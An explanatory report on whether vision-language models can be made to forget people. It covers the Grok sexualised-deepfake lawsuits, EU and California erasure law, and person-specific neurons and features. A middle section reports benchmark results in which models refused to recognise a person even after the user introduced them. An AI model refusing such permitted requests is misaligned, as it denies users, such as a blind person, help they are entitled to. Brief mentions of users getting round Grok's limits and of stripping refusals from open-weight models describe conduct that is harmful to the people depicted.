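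Erasure may not help here, and it could make matters worse. If developers remove the correct facts about a person but the model still answers questions about that person, its answers will be guesses. Developers would also have to train the edited model to respond "I don't know."

### Fake and sexual images

The largest recent case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026, Associated Press) gives the timeline from a lawsuit by Virginia. Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. By January, users were making realistic sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

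Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that users could make these images from ordinary photographs people had posted online. An image editor takes the face from the photograph and fills in the rest from what it has learned about bodies in general. It doesn't need a representation of the victim's identity, so erasing the victim from the weights would not have prevented the abuse. Removing the model's ability to draw nudity would have done more to prevent it.

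A model's stored knowledge of a person matters when a user types only a name. As described in the first section, image generators produce a poor likeness of people with few pictures in the training data, so generating images from a name alone mainly threatens celebrities. Anyone who wants to misuse a celebrity's face can also find plenty of photographs to upload.

xAI's first response was to stop non-paying users from generating or editing images. It also announced limits on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company was slow to act when they shared ways around the limits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still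 on the platform.

British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI over sexualised images and an abusive video that she says Grok made of her, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She wants the company to delete the images and stop Grok from making more. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. SpaceXSI says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on its services, and that it promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool.

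### What providers do instead

Providers can use several forms of suppression without erasing anyone from the model. They can train the model to decline certain requests, or give it instructions in a system prompt, which is text it receives before the user's message. They can also use separate software to check the request or the finished output and block it.

Providers also differ in what they train their models to decline. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to questions about people in photographs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied "I cannot and should not identify or name specific features of the person". GPT-4o answered "Unknown", which could equally mean that it did not recognise the face. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often described what was visible without identifying the person. Google's Gemini models gave none of the kinds of evasive answer the study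 counted, which fits Gemini 2.5 Flash's low refusal rate in MultiPriv. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Instructions in a system prompt can loosen a model's behaviour as well as restrict it. According to Virginia's complaint, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and imposed few restrictions on sexual content. The state argues that most major developers designed their products so that they could not make sexualised images. A block on all sexualised images protects people whether or not the model has learned them, and the provider doesn't need to know who they are.

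A measure that a provider builds into one product may be missing from another that runs the same model, as Virginia alleges about Grok's separate app. Erasing a person from the weights, if it worked, would apply everywhere the edited model runs.

Providers can also act against users. SpaceXSI says that it takes measures against accounts and notifies the police. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such action may deter others, but it comes after somebody has made the images.

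A provider can also offer a likeness opt-out, a list of people whom its image generator should not depict. This is close to what Asato is asking for. Enforcing the list is harder than keeping it. A filter that checks for names will miss an uploaded photograph with no name attached. A filter that checks for faces can catch the photograph, but the provider then has to store a faceprint of each person who opted out, and some of them may object to a company holding their biometric data.

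### The cost of refusing

Some people have good reasons to want a model to recognise someone. A blind user, for example, might want to know whether their sister is in the room. They could give the model a few photographs of her, so it would not need to have learned anything about her in training.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of personalisation on 23 models. They introduced a person, animal, object or fictional character through two reference pictures or a short description, then asked about new images. Some questions tested recognition, such as whether the person was in the picture. Others asked what the person would like, given a written list of their preferences. The researchers replaced every name with a placeholder, so a model could not use what it had learned about a name.

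The table compares the average accuracy of closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In both cases, the question immediately follows the introduction.

| Task | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Applying people's preferences | 52.8% | 37.0% |
| Recognising animals | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Recognising objects | 75.7% | 79.1% |
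| Recognising fictional characters | 67.3% | 65.3% |

Closed models did better with animals and objects but worse with people. These averages are not very reliable, because there were only five closed models and they differed widely. The refusals are stronger evidence. When the researchers introduced people through pictures, the model that refused most gave evasive answers to 2,237 of 7,501 questions about people (about 30%). This count leaves out replies that avoided the question by describing the image.

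One open-weight model, InternVL2.5-78B, also refused to recognise people. It was the only model in its family that the public could use through a web chatbot, and Kim and colleagues suspect that its developers added safety measures for that reason.

The benchmark may not reflect how models would treat a user's own family, because most of its pictures of people are portraits from films. A model trained to avoid naming celebrities could be more cautious with these portraits. Still, the results show that a model can refuse to recognise a person even after the user has said who they are. Such a refusal protects nobody's anonymity in that conversation.

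Erasure could in principle avoid this problem. A model that had lost the link between a stranger's face and name could still compare two photographs that a user supplied, provided it kept its general ability to process faces. An imprecise removal method might damage that ability too.

### How much harm would erasure prevent?

The case against relying on erasure is that most of the harms above can happen even if a model has learned nothing about the person. A face search engine can name strangers, a web search can find facts about a named person, and an image editor needs only a photograph. The Harvard experiment and the abuse of Grok show that people already use these methods. Someone who spends months getting their data removed from one model may therefore be almost as exposed as before.

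The benefit of erasing people from a model depends on how many of them other tools can still identify. If a model can name 100 people from photographs and a face search engine can name 90 of them, erasing all 100 from the model would protect only ten from a user with access to both. These figures are invented, and neither MultiPriv nor MMPB measures the actual overlap. Researchers could estimate it by giving the same photographs to a model and a search engine.

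Erasure should matter more for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can update its filters and suspend accounts, but it loses that control once people run the model on their own computers, where they can leave out the filters and use further training to remove the refusals. Some models hardly refuse even without that training. In MultiPriv, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 87% on the reasoning tasks, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter version. If such a model can name someone, the only lasting protection within the model is to remove the link to their name from its weights.

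The edit may have only suppressed the person's name, in which case further training on other material could bring it back. This is a more serious worry than a user teaching the model the person's face again. That would be easy for someone who already had photographs labelled with the right name, but such a user would not need the model to identify the person. A user who has only a stranger's photograph lacks the name needed for the training.

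Erasure should also help people who have little other exposure. A local newspaper might publish someone's name and photograph, then later take the article down. A search engine may drop the page, but a model trained on an older copy of the web could still connect the face to the name. The model might then be one of the few remaining ways to identify that person from a photograph.

However, Rubab and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that models are less likely to have learned such people. Erasure therefore probably helps most for a fairly small group of people who have enough pictures in the training data for a model to learn them, but few left elsewhere. One example might be someone who was briefly in the news and has since returned to private life.

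The alternatives may also become harder to use. *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) reports that regulators have begun to move from warnings to restrictions on wearable cameras. If they also restricted face search engines, what a model has stored about a person would matter more, especially in copies that people have already downloaded.

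## What does the law require when a person asks to be removed?

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Anna Berg, a fictional private person who was once briefly in the news, and a vision-language model names her. She asks the developer to remove her. Data protection law clearly covers photographs of her in the training data and the answer on the user's screen. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the model's weights also contain personal data about her. If they do, a right to erasure can apply to the model itself. Otherwise, she can only demand changes to the training data and the model's answers.

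### The right to erasure in the GDPR

Article 4(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Information that does not meet this definition is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

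Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. Berg can't withdraw consent, because nobody asked her for it. Her best options are to argue that the developer used her data unlawfully, or to object to its use under Article 21. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but applies only if people's interests and rights don't outweigh the developer's. People can object to the use of their data on this basis. Berg would explain what in her situation justifies her objection, and the developer would then have to stop using her data unless it could show compelling reasons to continue. Article 17 also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, which is much more likely to apply to a serving politician than to Berg.

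Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Under Recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. An image encoder's vector for a face might meet that description, since it can be used to match photographs of the same person. The developer could reply that it never set out to identify anyone. If Article 9 did apply, legitimate interest would not be enough, and the developer would also need one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent. No authority appears to have settled whether Article 9 applies to general-purpose models in this way.

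### Do the weights contain personal data?

The clearest argument that language models don't contain personal data is in the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A language model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores numbers that make "ller" a likely successor to "Mü" in some contexts, rather than the name itself. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person. The Commissioner argues that word fragments and the learned relations between them do not point to anyone. On this view, nothing in the model "relates" to a person, so it doesn't matter how easily someone could extract a name.

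Researchers have made language models reproduce personal data from their training text. The Commissioner's fallback argument is that this might count as disproportionate effort, or even be illegal in Germany. It takes expertise and money, and checking the result requires access to the training data. Denmark's authority had reached the Commissioner's main conclusion about models in 2023, by comparing them to statistical reports that contain only aggregated results.

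The argument from fragments seems too broad, because it would also imply that a digital photograph isn't personal data. No single pixel identifies anybody, but the photograph as a whole does. The Hamburg Commissioner rejects a similar comparison with encrypted files, arguing that a key restores the whole original but no key can restore a model's training data. But under Article 4, information about one identifiable person is enough, even if the whole training set can't be recovered.

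*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model which has memorised personal data could itself count as personal data. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, regards the prompt as the means of identifying a person. In its view, whether a model counts as personal data therefore depends on how likely the users of a particular application are to enter a prompt that would identify someone.

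The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a form that hides the link to a person. To call a model anonymous, a developer has to show that two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

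- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident

The test covers all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access. A model designed to answer questions about specific people with data from its training fails automatically. For other models, regulators decide case by case, and they may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. If a model withstands a known attack, that is evidence only that it resists that attack. The developer must prove that the model is anonymous. If its documentation does not support that claim, a regulator can find for that reason alone that the developer breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

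Euronews (2024) quoted an adviser at the campaign group EDRi who called the distinction between anonymous and non-anonymous models unrealistic in practice. She also warned that leaving so much to national authorities could make enforcement uneven.

### What the two views mean for a model that names faces

The Hamburg Commissioner discussed only language models, and the fallback argument is much weaker for faces. In Webster and Furon's test, GPT-4o's guesses from a single photograph included the right name for about half the people. This didn't require any training data, and a user could check a suggested name with a web search. A developer would struggle to show that a user was very unlikely to obtain these people's names. Under the EDPB's test, a model is not anonymous if even one person is exposed.

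| Issue | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| What can an erasure request reach? | Training data, inputs and outputs | The weights too, unless the model is anonymous |
| Does a filter on the name solve the problem? | It deals with the output, the only place where the model's use raises the issue | It makes queries less revealing but does not prevent direct extraction |
| Does storing the weights count as processing personal data? | No | Yes, if someone could reasonably obtain personal data from them |
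| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | Possibly, unless the model is anonymous |

The two views may lead to similar results for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer would probably start with a filter either way. The difference matters more for open-weight models. A company that only stores a downloaded copy has no duties under the GDPR on Hamburg's view, but it may hold personal data about Berg on the EDPB's view. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* points out that if models can contain personal data, companies that use someone else's model would have to check how it was trained, which could take considerable effort.

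Neither document is binding like a court judgment. The Commissioner's is a discussion paper, and the EDPB's opinion is guidance that national authorities must take into account. The discussion paper noted in July 2024 that the Court of Justice had not ruled on whether language models store personal data, and it still appears not to have done so.

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law and disagreed. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which users could retrieve almost word for word with simple prompts. Neither judgment decides Berg's case, because the test in copyright law is whether a work has been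 copied, while the test under the GDPR is whether information relates to a person. But the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model holds only abstract patterns.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people concerned. Applying this ruling, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation, state that if an organisation is likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the sender too. A developer who releases a model's weights would therefore have to consider what people who download them could extract.

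Under the draft, a ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids users to identify strangers would not by itself make a model anonymous. The draft also counts people as identified, even without their names, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. If a developer removed Berg's name but the model still linked her face to her old job, the model might still hold personal data about her.

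In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Millendorf reports in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the proposal would have added three sentences to the definition in Article 4(1). In essence, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This change might have helped companies that store or pass on models without querying them about people.

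A February 2026 draft dropped the revised GDPR definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and it keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

However, their position would state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already do so, but that the legal basis has been disputed. *AI* (2026), by the Vienna privacy group noyb, calls the plan "digital expropriation". The change would make it harder for Berg to argue that the training was unlawful, so she would depend more on her right to object. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its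 own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

The Commission's original proposal also included a rule for sensitive data that remains in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data, but if removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could lawfully suppress it instead, by preventing it from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

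### The ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, a separate rule in the EU's AI Act, Article 5(1)(e), has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV. The obvious targets are companies like Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of scraped photographs.

The developer of a vision-language model may scrape just as many faces, along with names, but it produces a set of weights, which would be hard to call a database. The Commission's guidelines on the ban exclude collections of faces used only to train or test models, provided that the people are not identified. That leaves unclear whether the ban covers models that learn to name people as a side effect of training, and no authority appears to have decided. Even if the ban did cover them, Article 5 would let regulators issue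 fines but would not give Berg a right to deletion.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California answered the question about weights in Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025 and amended the state's privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The test is what the system can produce, so Hamburg's argument about tokens would be unlikely to succeed there.

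The right to delete is narrower than this definition, because section 1798.105 covers only information that a business has collected *from* the consumer. The right plainly applies if a Californian uploads photographs to a chatbot and the company trains on them, but it probably doesn't if the company scraped a newspaper's photograph of the same person. The act also excludes much publicly available information, although biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge does not count as publicly available.

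A newer state law, the Delete Act, partly fills this gap. It applies to data brokers, businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, they have had to act on deletion requests sent through a single state website, including for information they did not get from the person. It is unclear whether selling access to a model that can name strangers would make a company a data broker, and no authority appears to have ruled on the question.

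Where the deletion right applies, California's regulations require a business to either erase the information permanently and completely, deidentify it, or aggregate it. A filter in front of an unchanged model does not obviously do any of these. There seems to be no published decision applying the rule to a model's weights.

US federal law gives people no general right to deletion, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete entire models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition in the app and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photographs to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photographs of users who had left, the face vectors it had made without users' express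 consent, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photographs. In 2023, the FTC obtained a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

These orders avoid the problem of removing individual people from a model by requiring the whole model to be deleted. This was practical because the companies had built specialised face-recognition systems from data they had mishandled on a large scale. The FTC negotiated the orders as settlements, so they don't give an individual the right to demand the same. Deleting a general-purpose model because it had learned one person would be far more drastic, and the FTC does not appear to have ordered it.

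### One request from start to finish

Suppose Berg lives in the EU and the developer relies on legitimate interest. She writes to object to the use of her data and ask for its erasure. The developer normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

The developer may not know which of its pictures show Berg. If so, the GDPR allows it to refuse her request until she supplies information that identifies her in the data. She would probably have to send her name and some photographs, even though she is asking the company to hold less information about her. It would also help to include the prompt and picture that made the model name her. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorised data along with a way to reproduce it, so that the developer can try suitable unlearning techniques. If the model refuses to name anyone, Berg might have to rely on an identity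 inference test, and the EDPB has not said whether such a statistical result would be enough.

**Deleting the source data.** This is the least controversial step. The developer can remove captions with her name and any pictures it can match to her, which keeps her out of future models trained on the same dataset but doesn't change the current model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, acknowledges that with present technology developers "cannot easily" delete personal data from a trained model. It treats this difficulty as one of the main consequences of scraping for the people affected, and therefore as a factor in whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest at all.

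**Filtering the outputs.** Regulators have come closest to accepting output filtering as an immediate remedy. The EDPB's draft calls for developers to act at once if sensitive data appears in a model's answers, for example by strengthening filters or restricting certain prompts. Italy's data protection authority allowed ChatGPT to resume service in April 2023 after OpenAI made several changes, including giving people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased. OpenAI maintained that correcting such information was not technically possible at the time.

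A filter can also block too much. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him. Blocking everything would not suit someone who only wants an error corrected, though it might suit Berg, who wants the model to say nothing about her.

**Unlearning.** The EDPB's draft says developers should consider unlearning in the longer term for sensitive data that keeps appearing in outputs. If a method could one day guarantee deletion, it might replace filters or retraining. The EDPB's 2024 opinion lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among possible safeguards. In these passages, the EDPB encourages developers to try unlearning but does not approve any existing method. No regulator appears to have accepted an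 unlearning method as enough to satisfy an erasure request.

It is also unclear how thorough unlearning would have to be. Sun and colleagues interpret Article 17 and California's deletion right as requiring that nobody can recover the person from the remaining evidence. In their benchmark, an attacker can only query the model. The EDPB's test for anonymity is stricter in this respect, because it also covers what someone could extract with direct access to the weights.

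**Retraining.** Retraining the model without Berg's data would be the most convincing remedy, but it could cost far more than her claim seems to justify. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in February 2025 guidance that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request, and that it would consider the solutions reasonably available to the developer. The EDPB says that in serious cases national authorities can order a developer to delete part of a dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. A single objection from a person whom the model learned by accident is unlikely to make such an order proportionate.

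Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the EDPB because it admits that models cannot easily unlearn but does not always adjust its demands to match. The objection has some merit, since a developer could follow every step in the draft and still not know whether it had complied. But relaxing the duty because removal is difficult would favour developers who trained on personal data without planning for requests like Berg's. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may be clearer.

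If the developer has released the weights, Berg also has to deal with copies on other people's computers. Article 17(2) requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who process the data that the person wants it erased. For a model, that might mean publishing an edited version and asking users to switch. Article 17(2) applies only if the weights contain personal data. No authority appears to have said what it would require of a developer whose model thousands of people have already downloaded.

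## Does a single neuron or feature stand for a single person?

If a model had one neuron for Anna Berg and used it for nothing else, the developer could meet her request by switching that neuron off. Researchers have found units that respond to one particular person, first in human brains and then in neural networks. But people often read too much into this finding, because it is easy to confuse three claims:

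1. The unit responds to the person.
2. The unit responds only to that person.
3. Changing the unit changes what the model says about the person.

A single edit would remove Berg cleanly only if all three were true and nothing else in the model carried the same information. That last condition is harder to establish.

### Neurons in the human brain

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures set off a response, then showed three to eight versions of each. They counted responses by "unit", meaning one neuron or a few neighbours whose signals the electrode could not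 separate.

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. For 38 of the 51, it was a person. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. Her written name looks nothing like her face, so the unit can't have been responding to a shared visual pattern. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name.

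The second claim has much weaker support. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different people or things. The most famous unit responded to all seven photographs that showed Jennifer Aniston alone, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later unit that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

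Quian Quiroga and colleagues were also suspicious of how quickly they had found matching pictures. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things (an invented figure) and each unit responded to exactly one of them, a set of 100 pictures would include the right one for only 1% of units. In the experiment, about 13% of units responded to at least one picture. The researchers had partly selected pictures that produced responses, which explains some of the difference. Even so, many units probably respond to several things, most of which the patient never saw during the experiment.

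Newer recordings show a similar pattern. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them also responded to the written name. One unit responded to "Professor Elger", presumably the epilepsy specialist who co-wrote the study. Patients can apparently have such cells for people they have met, as well as for celebrities.

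### The Trump neuron in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar units in CLIP's image encoder. They examined a late layer in four versions of the model and concentrated on one version with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. To work out what a neuron responded to, they collected the dataset images that activated it most, showed it pictures of English words, and generated artificial images that activated it as strongly as possible. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

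Some neurons responded to particular people, including Barack Obama, Adolf Hitler and Lady Gaga. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. These neurons responded strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. Neurons like these are in CLIP's image encoder, so they respond to a name only when it appears in a picture. CLIP processes typed captions in a separate text encoder, which would not change if someone edited these neurons.

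To test the Trump neuron more carefully, the researchers divided its activation range into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. A team member then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% had to do with Trump.

A very strong activation is therefore good evidence that a picture concerns Trump, though not necessarily that it shows his face, since a hat or a slogan can be enough. But the test does not measure how many pictures of Trump activate the neuron this strongly, a limit that Goh and colleagues point out. If many photographs of him activate it only moderately, the model must be using other neurons to recognise him.

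At lower activations, the neuron also responds to people other than Trump. The researchers collected photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches at a microphone and compared the neuron's activation for each. It responded to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, though more weakly than to Trump. The Obama neuron similarly responded to Michelle Obama. Because the next stage of the network receives the neuron's actual activation rather than a yes-or-no signal that Trump is present, even a weak response can help the model recognise Pence.

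Goh and colleagues state that the vast majority of the people these models recognise have no neuron of their own. The models represent them with combinations of neurons, often for related subjects. Pence's combination, for example, includes the Trump neuron. Which people get their own neuron is partly chance, but it also seems to depend on how often they appear in the data and how strongly the public reacts to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. In the models they studied, the neurons that responded to Clinton had stronger responses to other things.

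According to OpenAI's summary of the research, CLIP can often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron or break the city down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model stored the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

The evidence for the third claim is indirect. For words describing emotions, the researchers raised the activation of the most relevant neuron while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the image then matched the word better. They do not describe the same test for people's names. The Trump neuron very likely has some influence, because its layer feeds almost directly into the image's final vector. But these experiments don't show how well CLIP would recognise Trump without it.

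### A network with a Halle Berry unit

A simpler network shows how such a unit can form. In *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017) trained a model on pairs of pictures, one of a face and one of the printed name. The model had to reconstruct both pictures from a shared layer of 512 units, using as few active units as it could. Unit 326 came to respond to either Halle Berry's face or her name shown alone. A threshold on this unit classified faces as Berry or not with nearly 90% accuracy. Other units responded to George W. Bush, Colin Powell and Gerhard Schröder.

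The researchers deliberately added photographs of Berry until the dataset had 370 of her. It had 530 of Bush, and together they made up about one in six of its 5,763 faces. Using a whole unit for one face is efficient when a network has few units to spare and the face appears that often. Hardly anyone appears in such a large share of the pictures on the web.

Sparse coding also mattered. In a comparison network of the same size without it, only 27 of the 512 units responded to both faces and names, against 306 in the sparse model. The comparison network's most active units for Berry also responded strongly to other people. Therefore, not every network will develop a single-person unit, even with plenty of photographs.

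### Neurons that turn pictures into words

In a generative vision-language model, the language model has to turn visual tokens into words. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) looked for neurons that do this. The study used a single matrix to connect an image encoder trained without any text to a language model trained without any images. The visual tokens the matrix produced were no closer to meaningful words than random vectors were, so the translation into words had to happen inside the language model. The researchers found neurons there that responded to parts of an image and made related words more likely. One neuron responded to horses and promoted words such as "horses" and "racing".

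They then switched off neurons, starting with those that contributed most to a chosen word in the caption. Switching off as many as 6,400, about 1.4% of the language model's roughly 459,000 neurons of this kind, cut the word's probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. This is direct evidence for the third claim, but for large groups of neurons rather than single ones. All the words were for everyday things, and none was a person's name.

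Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP. They calculated how much neuron i contributes to output token t as follows:

$$s_{i,t}=o_i\,(w_i\cdot v_t)$$

Here o<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's activation, w<sub>i</sub> its output weights, and v<sub>t</sub> the vector the model uses to score the token. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and the product of its weights with the vector for "church" is 2, it adds 6 to the score for "church".

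The most important neurons for a word varied from picture to picture. The researchers took five images containing the same thing and listed the top 100 neurons for each. For some words in LLaVA, just over 20% of the neurons appeared on all five lists. In InstructBLIP, the overlap was usually more than 40%. A developer who found a person's neurons from one photograph could therefore miss many that the model uses for a different photograph of the same person.

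Pan and colleagues also report that neurons contributed far more to related words than to random ones. In LLaVA, the average contribution was 2.333 for ten related words and 0.014 for ten random words. However, the "related" words were the ones each neuron promoted most, so a large difference was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that a neuron serves only one concept.

Their evidence that neurons influence the caption is better. They added random noise to the output weights of the five neurons that contributed most to a word in a caption. For "sky", the new caption no longer mentioned the sky, but for "tree" the model produced gibberish. Adding the same noise to five random neurons changed nothing. A more careful edit made LLaVA call a bird a cat. The edit also worked on a second photograph of a bird and did not affect the caption of a river scene. These are single examples, so they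 show that such edits can work but not how often.

Names would be harder to edit than common nouns. The method replaces one token with another, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that many words consist of several tokens. Many names do too, and suppressing a fragment such as the "ller" in "Müller" would affect every other name that contains it.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

If a model represents someone as a direction across many neurons, researchers have to look for the direction. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, can suggest candidates. It learns a large set of directions d<sub>i</sub>, called features, and describes each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

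$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The number f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the strength of feature i, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so most features have zero strength for any given input.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that processes text and images. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They found features for famous people. Many features responded to both text and images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on activations from text.

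In its summary, Anthropic gives the scientist Rosalind Franklin as an example and says that such features respond to images of an entity and to its name in many languages. That is a general statement about a very large set of features. To show that one feature links Franklin's face to her name, researchers would have to test that feature with portraits that have no caption or other clues, and with photographs of similar-looking women.

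Templeton and colleagues treat specificity and influence as separate questions, similar to the second and third claims here. To measure specificity, they had another Claude model rate how well the text that activated a feature matched its description. For this test, they chose features that were easy to interpret, so the results may not apply to a typical feature. To test influence, they changed features and observed what the model wrote.

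The autoencoder also misses part of what the model represents. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside the features. Removing every feature that seemed to concern a person might still leave information about them in that remainder.

The published results for open vision-language models mostly concern attributes rather than identities. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows that individual neurons in this type of image encoder respond to mixtures of things. This is a reason for caution in generalizing from the Trump neuron, because Goh and colleagues studied an older type of encoder. The autoencoder features were cleaner, but the example from a dataset of celebrity faces was blondeness, which many people share. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*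 (2025) also applied autoencoders to image encoders, and *SAVERA* (2026) cites it as showing that changes to such features can affect the text a generative model produces. No published study appears to have tested a feature for a named person in one of these models separately with the face alone and with the typed name.

The most direct evidence about named people comes from the text encoder of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on this encoder, using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. They ranked each feature by how much more active it was in prompts naming a target person than in other prompts, then edited the top-ranked features during image generation.

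The Elon Musk experiment varied the number of edited features. The table gives a score that rises when pictures of him change and falls when other pictures change. The penalty controls how far a feature drops in the ranking if it is also active in prompts about other people.

| Features edited | Score with a weak penalty (0.1) | Score with a full penalty (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
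| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
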